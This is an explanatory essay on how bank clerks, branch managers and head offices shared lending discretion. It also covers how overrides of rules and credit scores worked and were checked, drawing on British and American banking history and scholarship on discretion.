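# Human discretion and automated rules in lending: what bank clerks, branch managers and credit scores show about human override

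## What is discretion, and what counts as overriding a rule?

Discretion in lending is a bank employee's power to choose among the permitted decisions on a loan using their own judgement. Before computers, banks divided this power among clerks, branch managers and head offices, and set rules and limits for each. Some managers could also depart from the rules, subject to checks. Lenders later adopted credit scoring, in which they calculate a number for each applicant from statistics on past borrowers and use it to decide most cases. Pål Vik, who interviewed 32 retired British bank staff for *The computer says no*, traces the American scoring industry to the late 1950s and the wide use of scores in British retail banking to the 1980s. Many lenders that adopted scores still allowed a person to overrule them.

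The same arrangement is now used well outside banking. An employee or official can often overrule an automated decision system, which is software that uses rules or a statistical model to make or recommend decisions about people. Banks have several decades of experience with how people use that power. The few terms needed to understand that experience are easiest to explain with a single loan.

### One loan, four powers

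In an invented case, Mrs Hall, who runs a hardware shop, asks her bank for £8,500 to refit it before Christmas. The bank's lending manual caps loans to shopkeepers at one tenth of the previous year's takings. Mrs Hall took £80,000, so her request is £500 over her £8,000 limit.

Four things now must or may happen. Each involves a separate power over the loan, and different people can hold these powers.

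| Power | What it means for Mrs Hall | Who might hold it in an old-style branch | Who might hold it in a bank that scores applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording the facts | Entering her takings and her five years without arrears | A clerk | Mrs Hall herself, on a form |
| Applying the rule | Comparing her request with the ceiling, or her score with the minimum | The clerk | Software |
| Departing from the rule | Lending her the money anyway | The branch manager | An underwriter (an employee who decides loan applications) at a central office |
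| Reviewing the decision | Reading the file months later and asking for an explanation | An inspector from head office | An analyst in the risk department |

Even the job of recording the facts can decide the case. If the clerk writes down takings of £85,000, the ceiling rises to £8,500 and the loan goes through. An inspector who reads only the file will find a loan that obeys the manual. A similar problem arises in law. Schneider (1992), in *Discretion and Rules*, distinguishes the discretion to make rules from the discretion to find facts and decide cases, but warns that judges often make rules while finding facts.

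### Limits, referrals and overrides

An authority limit is the largest loan a given employee may approve alone. Older banking texts call it a "discretionary limit". It is a different thing from the ceiling in the lending rule, since the ceiling depends on the borrower and the authority limit depends on the employee. Suppose Mrs Hall's branch manager has an authority limit of £10,000 and his assistant one of £5,000. The assistant could not approve a loan of £6,000 to Mrs Hall, although it would satisfy every rule in the manual. He would have to make a referral, which means passing the case to someone with a higher authority limit, usually with a recommendation. (Actual limits varied a great deal; one manager told Vik of a personal lending authority of £100,000.)

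An override is a decision by an authorised person that departs from what a rule or score prescribes. Suppose the manual lets branch managers exceed the ceiling by up to a tenth if they write down why. A manager who lends Mrs Hall £8,500 under that provision has overridden the ceiling. Without the provision, he would have broken the rule, even though the sum is well within his authority limit. If he lends her £6,000 because he thinks the refit is too ambitious, he is using ordinary discretion, not overriding the ceiling, because the ceiling only sets a maximum.

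Scores make overrides easier to count. Suppose the bank replaces the ceiling with a scorecard, a table that gives points for an applicant's characteristics. Applicants with higher totals are judged more likely to repay. The bank sets a cut-off score of 200, and the rule is to refuse anyone below it. Mrs Hall scores 190, but the manager approves her anyway. Approving an applicant who scores below the cut-off is a low-side override. The baker next door scores 230, but the manager refuses him after hearing that he is about to lose his lease. Refusing an applicant who scores at or above the cut-off is a high-side override. *Credit Card Lending*, a handbook for bank examiners from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, defines both terms the same way.

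The handbook also describes three ways banks use scores. Some let the score alone decide. Others approve high scores, reject low ones and send borderline cases to an underwriter, which the OCC says most large retail lenders do. Others treat the score as one consideration among many, which is close to judgmental lending, where a person's assessment decides instead of a score. An underwriter who refuses a borderline applicant does not override a rule, because the bank's own rule leaves that choice to the underwriter. So two banks might refuse the same baker for the same reason, and only one of them would record an override. A low override rate may therefore mean that staff rarely exercise judgement, or that the bank has built their judgement into the procedure.

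### Hard and soft information

The usual reason for letting the manager depart from the rule is that he knows something about Mrs Hall that the rule leaves out. Economists distinguish between hard and soft information. Hard information consists of facts that are easy to write down as numbers and for others to check, such as Mrs Hall's takings and her five years of punctual payments. Soft information is knowledge that is difficult to record or pass on, such as the manager's sense that she buys stock shrewdly and would sell her car before missing a payment.

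Liberti and Petersen (2018), in *Information*, treat hard and soft information as ends of a continuum, and they point out that putting a number on something does not make it hard. The manager could give Mrs Hall four out of five for character, but a stranger at head office would not know what this manager means by a four, or whom he would give a two. The score's meaning depends on who gave it and in what circumstances, so the person who collects soft information is often also the one who decides on it. One person can collect hard information and another can decide on it without losing anything that matters, because its meaning does not depend on who collected it.

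Some of the four powers are easier than others to separate from the person who has met the customer. A bank can have a clerk, or Mrs Hall herself, record the takings, and it can put the rule into software. The power to depart from the rule is harder to separate. If the manager has to refer the loan, he can describe his impression of Mrs Hall in a covering note, but whoever reads the note has to decide how far to trust him as well as how far to trust her.

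### Weber on calculable rules

Large organisations put much effort into keeping personal impressions out of their decisions, even if soft information is worth having. The classic explanation is in "Bureaucracy", a chapter of the German sociologist Max Weber's posthumous *Economy and Society*. By bureaucracy Weber meant work organised through fixed duties, a hierarchy of offices, written files, trained officials and general rules. He considered the largest capitalist firms unequalled models of it, and a bank with a lending manual, authority limits and inspectors fits the description well. The defining feature of bureaucracy is that officials conduct business "according to calculable rules" and "without regard for persons".

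Weber thought rule by regular procedure brought large gains. It makes work faster, more precise and cheaper, and it lets people predict what the office will do, which a market economy needs. It also goes with the demand for equality before the law and a horror of privilege, since an official who decides case by case can favour whom he likes. For Mrs Hall, this means that the ceiling is the same whether or not she knows the manager socially. The hierarchy also lets her appeal in a regulated way from a lower office to a higher one.

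The losses are harder to state, partly because Weber describes them more often than he criticizes them. He wrote that bureaucracy develops more perfectly the more it is "dehumanized", meaning that it excludes love, hatred and everything else that escapes calculation. He mentions only in a parenthesis that it also makes it harder to handle each case in the way that suits it best. Elsewhere he argues that formal equality does little for people without property, who want decisions that take account of their actual position, and that this demand must conflict with rule-bound administration. A loan ceiling of one tenth of takings, for example, treats shopkeepers with the same takings alike but offers nothing to someone who has no shop yet.

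Vik applies this to the bank manager and finds that the same power to consider an applicant personally lets a manager act from loyalty or compassion, or from favouritism or prejudice.

An override can still be consistent with bureaucracy in Weber's sense. He notes how angrily people reject the idea of the judge as an automaton, with documents going in at the top and a verdict coming out at the bottom. Officials may have room to respond to individual circumstances, but he thought it essential that a system of "rationally debatable 'reasons'" stand behind each act. A manager who lends the extra £500 and writes that a competing shop has just closed is still inside such a system, while one who lends it because he likes Mrs Hall is not, even though the loans may be otherwise identical.

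### Davis and Dworkin on discretion

Lawyers have argued about the same problem, mostly with public officials in mind. The most influential attack on loose discretion is *Discretionary Justice* (1969) by Kenneth Culp Davis, an American professor of administrative law. For Davis, an official has discretion when the effective limits on his power leave him free to choose between courses of action, including doing nothing. He believed that the worst injustice happens where rules give little guidance and emotion or favouritism can influence decisions. He included leniency in this, since "the power to be lenient is the power to discriminate". A low-side override may therefore be kind to one borrower and unfair to others. If the manager lends Mrs Hall more than the ceiling allows, somebody else with the same takings has probably been held to it.

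Davis proposed eliminating unnecessary discretion and then confining, structuring and checking the rest. He wanted the best degree of control for each setting, not the greatest. In a bank, the authority limit and the one-tenth tolerance confine the manager's discretion, the duty to write down a reason structures it by bringing it into the open, and the inspector checks it.

The sociologist Albert Reiss (1970), reviewing the book, found the proposals reasonable but poorly supported. He objected that Davis offered no evidence that uncontrolled discretion caused the injustice he described, cited no studies of what happened when an organisation tightened its rules, and did not explain how to find the best degree of control. Reiss also doubted that rules were safer than discretion, because rules can be arbitrary too, and because adding detailed rules gives an official more to choose from. These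 objections are serious, and answering most of them would require data that Davis did not have.

In a 1967 article, the American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin compared discretion to the hole in a doughnut, an area that exists only because a belt of restriction surrounds it. He distinguished two weak senses of the word from a strong one, as Schneider sets out. In the first weak sense, an official has discretion when he cannot apply his standards mechanically and has to use judgement. In the second, he has it when nobody can review and reverse his decision. In the strong sense, he has it when the standards leave him free to decide either way.

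A bank manager has mostly weak discretion. A manager told to lend only to sound traders must judge who is sound, but is not free to choose unsound ones. His decisions within his authority limit are also nearly final, since he needs nobody's approval and an inspector who disagrees months later cannot easily recall the money. If he has strong discretion anywhere, it is in the wider running of the branch. One former Barclays manager told Vik that in the early 1980s he was "left to my own devices" over whether to lend more, attract deposits or sell insurance, so long as he developed the business.

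C. J. Davis (2022), in *Prosecutorial discretion in international criminal justice*, reasonably objects that the doughnut metaphor counts formal rules as limits on choice but leaves out other forces that steer decisions just as firmly. The objection partly applies to banks. Vik's managers described sales targets that reduced their autonomy without removing any of their formal discretion. A lending manual alone is therefore weak evidence of how freely anyone lent.

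### Why lending is a good test

A manager with weak discretion can make a wrong decision, because there is a standard he has to apply. Such mistakes show up unusually often in lending, because banks make very large numbers of loan decisions, have written down many of their rules, and can see whether borrowers repay.

One loan proves very little, because Mrs Hall may repay in full even if the ceiling is a sensible rule for shopkeepers in general. With thousands of loans, a bank can compare groups, and the OCC recommends comparing low-side overrides with the applicants who only just passed. If managers know something useful about the people they approve at 190, those borrowers should repay about as well as the ones who scored 200 or 205. Banks typically sort their overrides by the reason given and the analyst who approved them, so they can also compare results by reason and by analyst. A bulletin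 from the OCC (1997) told banks to review how their overrides performed, and listed excessive overrides among the misuses of scoring that examiners had found.

The bank can't use repayment to judge the manager's refusal of the baker at 230, because the baker never borrows from it. This makes high-side overrides much harder to assess than low-side ones. Repayment also doesn't show whether a manager is fair. He could pick only good borrowers while turning away equally good ones from a group he dislikes, and his loans would still have an excellent repayment record. Reiss made a related point about civil rights cases, where it is often impossible to demonstrate the injustice to one individual and much easier to show that an employer discriminates against a group. To find such discrimination in a bank, an investigator would need records of the refusals as well as the loans.

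## What could a clerk, a branch manager and head office each decide?

Most of what historians know about lending before credit scores comes from the ledgers that branches kept on their customers and the memories of people who worked there. *Trust and virtue in banking* (Newton, 2000) uses the ledgers of English and Welsh banks from about 1870 to 1920, and *The Demise of the Bank Branch Manager* (Vik, 2014) relies on interviews with retired managers, most of whom joined a bank in the 1950s or 1960s. The division of power looks much the same in both, though some forty years separate them. A manager could lend up to a limit set by head office, which decided anything larger. His clerks did most of the work around a loan but usually had no power to make one.

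Lending limits became necessary as banks grew. In 1874 the average joint-stock bank (one owned by shareholders) had about ten branches, and its directors were often local businessmen who knew the borrowers. After decades of mergers, the directors were in London and could not know borrowers in distant towns, so they needed someone local whom they could trust to lend up to a fixed amount.

### Clerks

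A typical branch of the 1960s had a manager and, under him, a chief clerk who ran everything except the lending. Midland staff called the chief clerk the "accountant", though he wasn't one. The cashiers took deposits and cashed cheques, the accounts department kept the books, and other clerks dealt with securities and foreign business. Larger branches also had assistant or deputy managers, who made loans too. NatWest Group's *The banks on the eve of war, 1914* describes a similar arrangement in the larger branches of 1914, where the manager worked with an accountant or chief clerk, tellers at the counter, ledger keepers behind the scenes, and some apprentices and messengers.

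A securities clerk registered and stored whatever a borrower had pledged, such as shares, a life policy or the deeds to land. If he found that a document was missing, that might hold up the loan, but someone else decided whether the loan was a good idea.

Cheques were more awkward. If a customer with £20 in his account writes a cheque for £50 and the branch pays it, the bank has lent him £30. On the division of duties that Vik describes, that decision belonged to the manager or an assistant manager, not the cashier. Practice may well have been looser. Some customers certainly drew more than had been agreed. At the Brighton branch of the National Provincial Bank in 1906, a firm of corn merchants would "occasionally exceed the sanctioned limit without notice", and the manager noted that they were "considered good".

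Staff had very little freedom in giving opinions, which were a bank's replies to outsiders, such as other banks or traders, who wanted to know whether one of its customers was good for a certain sum. In April 1910 one of Midland's joint general managers wrote to branches about how to word them, in a letter that Newton reprints. Every written opinion had to go out on Form No. 570, unsigned and with the customer's initials instead of his name. It had to begin "Are considered to be" and not "We believe them to be", presumably so that nobody at the bank appeared to vouch for the customer. The manager "or other officer" could give the opinion, but had little to choose beyond the adjective.

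Most of the men who did this work hoped to move on from it. Vik's managers typically joined straight from school at 16 or 17 as junior clerks, then moved to the till, to securities or foreign business, and to chief clerk. Many also spent a few years at a regional or local head office, inspecting branches or assessing applications that managers had referred. On average they waited about 20 years for a branch of their own, though the quickest took four. They changed jobs every 18 months to two years, and until the 1980s the bank assigned each job instead of inviting applications. When one clerk objected to a posting, the personnel manager threatened to lose his promotion card and leave him where he was until he retired.

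This was a slow way to staff a branch, but it let the bank judge thoroughly whose judgement to trust. By the time a man held a lending limit, his seniors had watched him for years and read reports on his work. They had also read his bank statements, because staff could not borrow from anybody without the bank's consent. If he had worked in lending control, he also knew how referrals looked to the people who received them. But the system also selected for obedience. One young clerk asked his manager a question at a staff meeting and later learned that the bank had considered him "a trifle brash". He partly blamed the incident for not being promoted further.

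Clerks' prospects were worse before the First World War than in the 1960s, when banks were opening branches and hiring heavily. In *Salaries and promotion opportunities in the English banking industry, 1890-1936*, Seltzer (2010) used the records of three northern English banks to show that clerks' real pay fell between the 1890s and the war and that promotion to branch manager became harder. *The Bank Clerk*, a newspaper report of March 1914, describes an inquiry by London's *Daily Telegraph* that found banking had lost its appeal for boys and their parents.

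Women had hardly any route to promotion. Barings, a merchant bank in London, had women clerks by 1882, working under a "Lady Superintendent". When it brought women into its typing department in 1896, it made them and the male staff exchange ordinary work "through the windows" (Peacock, 2023). The First World War quickly opened the joint-stock banks to women. Parr's, for example, employed 23 women in January 1915 and 425 a year later, according to NatWest Group's *Our first female staff*. In July 1917 the National Bank of Scotland authorised 19 women to sign banknotes on the accountant's behalf, but this gave them no authority over lending.

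Half a century later women still rarely became managers, and only two of the 25 branch managers in Vik's sample were women. No rule barred them, but managers normally had to pass the Institute of Bankers' examinations, and seniors encouraged young men to sit them and discouraged young women. One woman whose manager told her not to bother took it as a challenge and ended up running a very large branch in the 1980s. When a male manager pressed for a woman's promotion in the early 1980s, the personnel department told him to stop encouraging women, since she would soon be pregnant and leave. He also thought the banks doubted whether customers would accept a woman as manager. As a result, nearly everyone with a lending limit was a man, and the informal judgement banks used to choose good lenders also kept women from becoming lenders.

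### An application in about 1908

In an invented case set in 1908, Mr Dale, a bootmaker in a northern town, asks his branch for a £1,500 overdraft to buy leather. This would let him draw his account below zero by up to that amount.

The manager would first interview Dale, and he or one of his staff might visit the workshop to look at the stock and machines. If Dale kept a private account at the same branch, the manager would check that too. Then he would read the branch's records on Dale. Banks kept "opinion" books, which collected the views of directors, other managers, suppliers and other banks on a customer, and "character" books, which set out the customer's standing. The names and uses of these books varied between banks. In Midland's branches, the opinion book held copies of the opinions the branch had given to outsiders.

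Despite their name, character books dealt largely with customers' finances. The National Provincial's head office told its Bradford branch what to record in the one it kept from 1912 to 1923. The branch had to list the customer's means first: stock, debts owed to him, investments, land and other property, whether that property was mortgaged, and his own liabilities. Where the branch had balance sheets, the clerk or manager had to copy them into ruled columns to make several years easy to compare. The "Misc. information" entry covered any guarantees the customer had given for other people's debts, his business habits, and his "character and connections (if of value)". Newton found no instruction on how a manager was supposed to judge character.

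The manager then examined the balance sheet. Under the National Provincial's 1914 rule book, managers were to scrutinise balance sheets, preferably audited ones, draw attention to unusual movements, and be suspicious of "abnormal turnovers and large withdrawals of cash". If Dale's accounts made no sense, the manager could ask him to have an accountant draw up proper ones. A customer might refuse to cooperate. In 1903 the Tunstall branch manager described one who would not estimate his means as a highly respectable and reliable old client with a "very touchy temperament".

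The manager would also ask what Dale could pledge, though many borrowers pledged nothing. Newton cites an estimate by the historians Forrest Capie and Michael Collins that over half of the overdrafts to provincial industrial firms between 1870 and 1914 had no formal security. These loans rested on a personal guarantee or the customer's word alone, so the manager's view of the borrower mattered a great deal.

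Newton says it is unclear from the records how much weight managers gave to each kind of information, and the 1914 rule book doesn't clarify this.

### What bankers meant by "respectable"

The books describe good customers as sound, safe, steady, industrious, thrifty and, above all, respectable. These words sound moral, but Newton thinks that when English and Welsh managers called a customer respectable, they mostly meant that he paid his debts. The historian Monika Pohle has argued something closer to the moral reading for French and German bankers of the nineteenth century, for whom a man's reputation could replace his balance sheet entirely.

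Her best evidence comes from the Whitechapel branch of Midland, in the East End of London. Two brothers who dealt in rags had banked there since 1898, and from 1908 the bank described them in its opinion book as trustworthy, respectable and prompt in meeting their engagements. Sums of £50 to £500 were well within their usual business. The bank also noted twice that the brothers had recently served six months' hard labour for handling stolen property, and the praise resumed after each note. A prison sentence must have hurt their standing among their neighbours, but the bank had seen ten years of their payments and had no complaint.

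One pair of brothers could be an exception, but the phrases managers used to qualify their praise support the same reading. Managers wrote that a customer was safe "for that amount", responsible "for the figures" or trustworthy "for business engagements". One described a woman who ran a boot and shoe company as respectable "judging from the turnover on the company's a/c". A manager in Southsea noted that a customer gave a good deal to charity, which suggests he was kind and had money to spare. A draper in the same town had a well-to-do uncle who would help him if needed. Managers did sometimes separate character from business ability. The Worcester branch of the National Provincial thought one stationer very respectable, steady and reliable "but not a very good man of business".

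Newton does not discuss the fact that several of the entries read like replies to outsiders. One Whitechapel entry mentions transactions "to the extent of your figures", and a manager in Ashton would not recommend "you" to trust a man without security. If they are replies, they show what a branch was willing to tell another firm about its customer, which may not quite match what it would lend him. A bank had reasons to speak well of its own customers, and commercial reasons to keep the rag merchants in business. Still, the manager who mentions hard labour and then writes "respectable" is at least using the word in the sense Newton suggests, whoever was going to read it.

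Defining respectability by repayment did not make the assessment reliable. A shoe manufacturer in East London had banked with Midland since 1868, and the branch thought the firm very respectable and trustworthy, but it went bankrupt in 1909. Managers could also disagree about the same customer. In 1901 the manager at Tunstall called one borrower "very industrious and steady". By 1905 a new manager considered the £100 that his predecessor had lent "most very unjustified" and called it in. The borrower may have changed in four years, but the new manager was criticising the original decision. As Liberti and Petersen would expect of soft information, the meaning of "steady" depended on the manager who wrote it.

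The evidence also has a gap that matters for fairness. Branches wrote these books about customers and people somebody had asked about, so a person whom the manager disliked on sight and who never opened an account would probably not appear in them. Newton's finding that bankers cared more about payment than morals therefore holds for their customers, but it is much weaker evidence about whom they turned away.

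### Limits and referrals

Dale's manager likes what he sees, but whether he can say yes depends on his bank. Newton gives figures for four banks, and the figures do not all measure the same thing.

| Bank | What the figure is | Amount | Dale's £1,500 in 1908 |
|---|---|---|---|
| London Joint Stock | Branch manager's authority limit | A few hundred pounds | Manager must refer it |
| City Bank | Branch manager's authority limit, per customer | £500 to £1,000, depending on the branch | Above the limit at every branch |
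| London, County and Westminster | Country manager's authority limit | £250 before 1909, £500 after | Manager must refer it |
| Midland | Sum above which the board had to approve | £2,000 | Board need not see it |

(The City Bank row is an illustration, because Midland had taken that bank over in 1898. The third bank got its name only in 1909, when two older ones merged, and that was also the year its country managers' limit doubled.)

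The £2,000 in the last row is the threshold above which Midland's board had to see a loan, and it may not have been the branch managers' own limit. Newton says only that the threshold left them some discretion. Midland had general managers between the branches and the board, and they may well have handled a good share of the loans below £2,000. The figure therefore doesn't show that Midland's branch managers had four times the authority of their rivals. Dale's request would not have reached the board at Midland, but it might still have been referred beyond the branch.

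*Banking Principles And Practice*, a Canadian textbook by Patterson, describes four levels of lending authority. Each branch manager had a limit that varied with the size and importance of his branch. He sent larger applications to a district superintendent, who looked after 50 to 100 branches, and a copy to head office. If the loan exceeded the superintendent's own limit, the superintendent wrote to head office with his recommendation, and the general manager either authorised the loan or put it before the board. The board's threshold was $1,000 in a small bank and $5,000 or $10,000 in a large one. At the exchange rate before the First World War, $10,000 was a little over £2,000, almost exactly Midland's figure. In Patterson's account that was the general manager's limit, and superintendents and branch managers had lower ones, which is another reason to doubt that a Midland branch manager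 could lend £1,999.

Patterson justifies this arrangement partly by the number of applications, which was too large for a board to read them all. He also argues that the board did not need to, because losses on small loans were never serious and directors' supervision would not have prevented them. Banks failed, he wrote, because a few large accounts went bad. He presents this as a lesson of experience and gives no figures. His argument explains why a bank would let a manager make small mistakes by himself, but it doesn't show whether the manager's decisions on small loans were good.

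Patterson insists that a manager who refers a loan upwards include a "definite recommendation" in the application. It also included a detailed comparison of the customer's last two statements, a summary of the past five or six years, and a copy of the balance sheet with space at the foot for the manager's own revaluation of the assets. So Dale's manager would have to write down what he thought the leather and the machines would really fetch, expressing soft information as a number. The superintendent had some idea of how far to trust that number from the years of postings and reports.

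By the 1960s, British banks had much the same system with different titles. The managers in Vik's study referred their larger loans to a regional or local head office, and less often to the national one. They had more discretion when the customer offered security or when they were renewing a loan that had gone well. A manager's lending limit rose with his seniority and the size of the branch. Barclays graded its branches from BM1 to about BM9, and a manager could move up a grade by building up the business at his own branch. Small sub-branches had no manager and could not lend at all. Managers treated the limit as a mark of rank because it showed how far the bank trusted them. Some had ways of getting round it, and inspectors visited to catch them.

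At Barclays, most of the local directors, who ranked above the branch managers, came from the old banking families whose firms the bank had absorbed. Staff called them the "blue bloods". One manager remembered them arriving from Eton, Oxford and the Guards and becoming local directors in their early thirties, an age at which most of his colleagues were still years away from managing a branch. A branch manager who had spent 20 years learning to judge shopkeepers might have to send his recommendation to someone who had been in the bank for about half as long.

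Lending limits normally applied only to approvals. In Patterson's account, the manager prepares the papers once he "decides that a loan of this nature is desirable". If he thinks it undesirable, he has nothing to send. Dale's manager could not lend him £1,500 on his own authority, but he could refuse him £1,500, or £15,000, without asking anybody. Patterson advised managers to refuse quickly, because a prompt no was often better than a late yes, and to give the bank the benefit of the doubt every time. In a bank run this way, several people checked each large loan that was made, but often nobody checked the refusals.

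American banks that lent small sums to wage earners had the same difficulty studying their own decisions. Chapman (1940), in *Factors Affecting Credit Risk in Personal Lending*, collected records from 21 banks with personal loan departments. He described loan officers as choosing on the basis of experience "and to some extent intuition". One large city bank had recorded its reasons for turning down 1,713 people, which British branches rarely did. It attributed 44 per cent of the refusals to a weak statement, which usually meant too little income, an unsteady job or unsatisfactory co-signers. Another 22 per cent of the refused applicants had not mentioned existing debts elsewhere, and 17 per cent had paid badly before.

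These reasons look sober, and character appears in them mainly as a failure to admit a debt, which is close to what Newton's managers meant by the word. But a loan officer chose the reason after making the decision, and an officer who went by intuition could usually find something weak in a statement. Chapman also saw that he could not know how many of the 1,713 would have repaid, so he wrote that his figures could show whether credit men should have been stricter, but not whether they should have been more lenient.

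### The shop assistant's limit

Department stores faced a smaller version of the same problem while the customer stood at the counter. A "floor limit" is the amount above which a shop assistant must get authorisation before completing a sale on credit. The phrase comes from the early years of payment cards, and Cryptosmith's *Pragmatic Security*, a history of the Visa card, uses it in that sense, but stores had such limits long before. Without them, every credit sale had to go to a credit man, who kept track of customers and decided whether to trust them. The background section of *Credit control system*, an American patent of 1973, describes the oldest method, in which the shop sent him the sales slip by messenger and everyone waited for the messenger to return.

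In their 1928 Massachusetts Institute of Technology thesis, *The Application of Central Merchandise Control to the Credit Authorization Problem*, Noonan and Brown studied how four Boston stores handled credit authorization. Jordan Marsh, the store they describe in most detail, had about 125,000 charge accounts. A credit man interviewed each applicant but mostly applied a rule. Anyone who owned property could have an account. Otherwise, a woman needed a salary of $1,000 a year and a man $1,500. Applicants with neither property nor the required salary had to find a property owner willing to cover the debt.

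After that, the assistant on the floor had to settle separately whether the person in front of her was really the customer and whether the account was good. Regular customers carried a numbered metal token called a coin. With it, a customer could buy up to $25 of goods without a check by the credit office. Without it, a signature was enough for purchases up to $2, and for purchases up to $10 the assistant herself had to identify the customer. Above $10 the floorman also had to sign, and the sale went to the credit office. While the assistant's colleague wrapped the parcel, a credit clerk looked up the account and, if it was good, pressed a button that punched an approval into the sales slip at the other end of the line. If it was not, the assistant fetched the floor superintendent, who either smoothed things over or sent the customer to the credit department.

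The other stores set different limits. At Gilchrist's, a customer with her coin needed a telephone check from $5 and a floor manager's signature from $10. Filene's checked every sale, whatever the price, to customers who took their goods with them. The cashier looked through a list of bad accounts and then telephoned an operator, who dictated a code number for her to write on the slip, so that no cashier could approve a sale by herself. Noonan and Brown found that Gilchrist's enforced the overall credit limit on an account, while other stores almost ignored it. They thought the stores' problems were basically alike and had little patience with the claim that each needed its own system.

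R. H. White's had the most interesting of the four policies. About half of all its sales were for less than $2, and assistants could release any of these without a check if the customer was taking the goods away. The managers reasoned that such small sums were unlikely to attract professional thieves and that only employees knew about the rule. In about three years they had seen no appreciable loss. This is Patterson's argument about small loans, and the store's experience gives it some support.

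The floor limit depended on secrecy. When banks began issuing cards that many shops could accept, every merchant had to know the limit to apply it. Dishonest merchants soon put through bogus sales just small enough to avoid authorisation.

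## Who could depart from the rules, why, and who checked them?

The manager of a British branch was almost always the one who could depart from the lending rules. Clerks did not make loans, and head office learned of a departure only if the manager asked first, reported it afterwards or got caught. American banks and finance companies left the same choice to a credit manager and the loan officers under him. How often they broke a rule depends partly on how firm the rules were, and most rules were not very firm.

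### Rules of thumb

American consumer lenders shared lending rules at their conferences. Poon (2012) quotes several from the 1950s in *What Lenders See*, a history of the scorecards made by the company Fair Isaac. In 1951 the president of the National Retail Credit Association advised lenders to take a second look at any applicant whose monthly payments would exceed 25 per cent of monthly income, because such borrowers might keep falling behind. In 1955 a vice-president of a Chicago finance company gave firmer terms for car loans, with at least one third of the price down and no more than 24 months to pay. He compared these terms to a doctor's prescription and said forty years of experience had proved them.

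Suppose a man who earns $400 a month wants a car that costs $2,400. He puts down $800 and borrows $1,600 over 24 months, which comes to about $67 a month before interest. That satisfies the car rule. But he also pays $50 a month for furniture, so his payments total $117, or 29 per cent of his income. The first rule requires a second look at that level but leaves the decision to the loan officer. An officer who approves the loan has used ordinary discretion and hasn't overridden a rule. If the man has only $600 to put down and the officer lends to him anyway, the officer has broken the car rule.

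The retail association's president also thought that a shop's strictness should depend on its profit margin, since a shop that earns little on each sale cannot afford many bad debts. Two shops that followed his advice could therefore treat the same customer differently. Poon notes that by the middle of the century, competition was pushing lenders past their old limits on the size and length of loans, and nobody had yet seen how those loans would turn out.

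The people who wrote credit policies did not expect them to settle every case. The *Credit Management Handbook* of 1965, an American manual for credit managers in all trades, described policy as a guide that "never offers a definitive solution", and accepted that staff would sometimes decide against even an explicit policy. According to the handbook, most American credit policy was informal and unwritten. In 1957 a bank vice-president from Scranton, Pennsylvania, complained that many banks had lost a loan officer to sudden death or illness and found that all the credit information had been in his head. Such a bank would have had trouble finding out whether he had followed its policy.

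British managers had checklists. One former Midland manager told Vik that he used PARSERS, a list of headings that began with the person, the amount and the repayment, and went on to the security and the interest the bank would earn. The list covered what to ask about but set no thresholds. He said the interview would be a lot shorter if an applicant didn't convince him on the first heading, the person. A manager could hardly break such a rule except by skipping a heading. He could clearly break the rules that set a sum, which were his own authority limit and the bank's limit on a customer's overdraft.

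### Old customers

Brighton corn merchants drew more than their agreed limit without notice in 1906, and Newton found that a second firm at the same branch also did this when it was buying cargoes of wheat. The manager thought the second firm was old, respectable and "considered quite responsible".

A wheat merchant has to pay for a cargo when it comes up for sale and can repay the bank once he has sold the grain. A bank that fixes his limit months earlier can't know when the next good cargo will arrive. The manager had presumably watched the overdraft rise and fall for years, and he judged that it would fall again. Strictly, the customer broke the limit and the manager overrode it by paying the cheques. Customers may not always have seen the limit as a maximum. A humorous writer in The Spectator (1932) wondered whether "limit" meant the most a customer could draw or, as customers often seemed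 to think, "the figure below which his overdraft must not sink".

The branch didn't treat everyone this way. In 1907 it recorded that another customer should have no overdraft unless he gave proper security. The manager's tolerance didn't rest on soft information alone, because the favoured customers in Newton's examples also did substantial business, had pledged security or owned valuable property and stock. A harder case is a Wiltshire farmer whom his manager described as "seriously pinched by a large debt". The figures were against him, but the manager stood by him as an old and trusted customer who was likely to do well when times improved. That judgment depended on the prospects for farming as well as on the farmer himself. Newton does not report whether he recovered.

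Vik's interviewees gave examples of things they knew about customers that an application form would have missed. Bank statements used to name the people a customer paid, so one Barclays manager could see who was writing cheques to a bookmaker. Another manager contrasted borrowers who would go without a meal to repay the bank with borrowers who would let the bank wait. A third visited customers at work to see how they ran their businesses and whether they were good people to work for. She said the visits gave her a feel for whether a loan was right, but that she couldn't describe where the feeling came from.

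A written recommendation could include the bookmaker's cheques, which somebody else could then argue about, but not her feeling. The feeling may have been sound, since people often recognise patterns they can't put into words, but nobody at head office could test it or learn from it. Nothing in her account shows that it was a better guide than the balance sheet.

### Keeping customers and protecting them

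Some departures had more to do with the bank's interests than with anything the manager knew. One Barclays man explained this to Vik using an imagined electronics company in Milton Keynes in 1978. The company has a £40,000 overdraft, customers owe it £30,000, and the manager thinks he has lent as much as he should. The owner now has a nearly full order book and wants £100,000. Before banks competed seriously for each other's customers, the manager could have refused. Now the owner can go to National Westminster down the street, which wants new business. If he does, the branch loses profit and the manager is less likely to be promoted.

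A manager who gives in for fear of losing the account will write that he is supporting an established customer with a good order book. The Brighton manager, who believed in the loan, could have written much the same about the wheat. Because the files would look alike, inspectors and historians have difficulty telling a good reason for an override from a bad one.

American lenders also bent the rules when borrowers fell behind. In 1950 an assistant vice-president of the National City Bank of New York told a conference that the surest way to get repeated defaults was to insist on payments a borrower couldn't manage. Other speakers whom Poon quotes advised collectors to sit down with the borrower, go through his income and fixed expenses, and give him every break they could. This kept the customer and often recovered the money. By the end of 1953 National City was losing only 0.3 per cent of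 its average outstanding loans. This suggests that a lender could be flexible without losing much money, although careful selection and persistent collecting may explain as much of the low loss rate.

Managers also refused loans to protect borrowers from themselves. Vik opens his thesis with a London manager he calls Peter and a property developer who had done well by converting houses into flats. The developer borrowed heavily to buy a hotel. By then the bank had moved its business lending out of the branches, so Peter had no say. When property prices fell in the recession of the early 1990s, the bank took the developer's assets, and by Peter's account the man died of drink. Peter was appalled and said he would never have allowed the loan, because the customer had never run a hotel.

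Peter may well be right, but he judged the loan after he knew how it had ended, and he never had to make the decision. His reason would also have stopped some good loans, since the developer had presumably never converted a house before the first one. A refusal like this takes a choice away from the customer, who might have had nowhere else to go in the years before competition. Under a scoring system the refusal could count as a high-side override, but in Peter's branch it would have been ordinary discretion, and probably nobody would have reviewed it.

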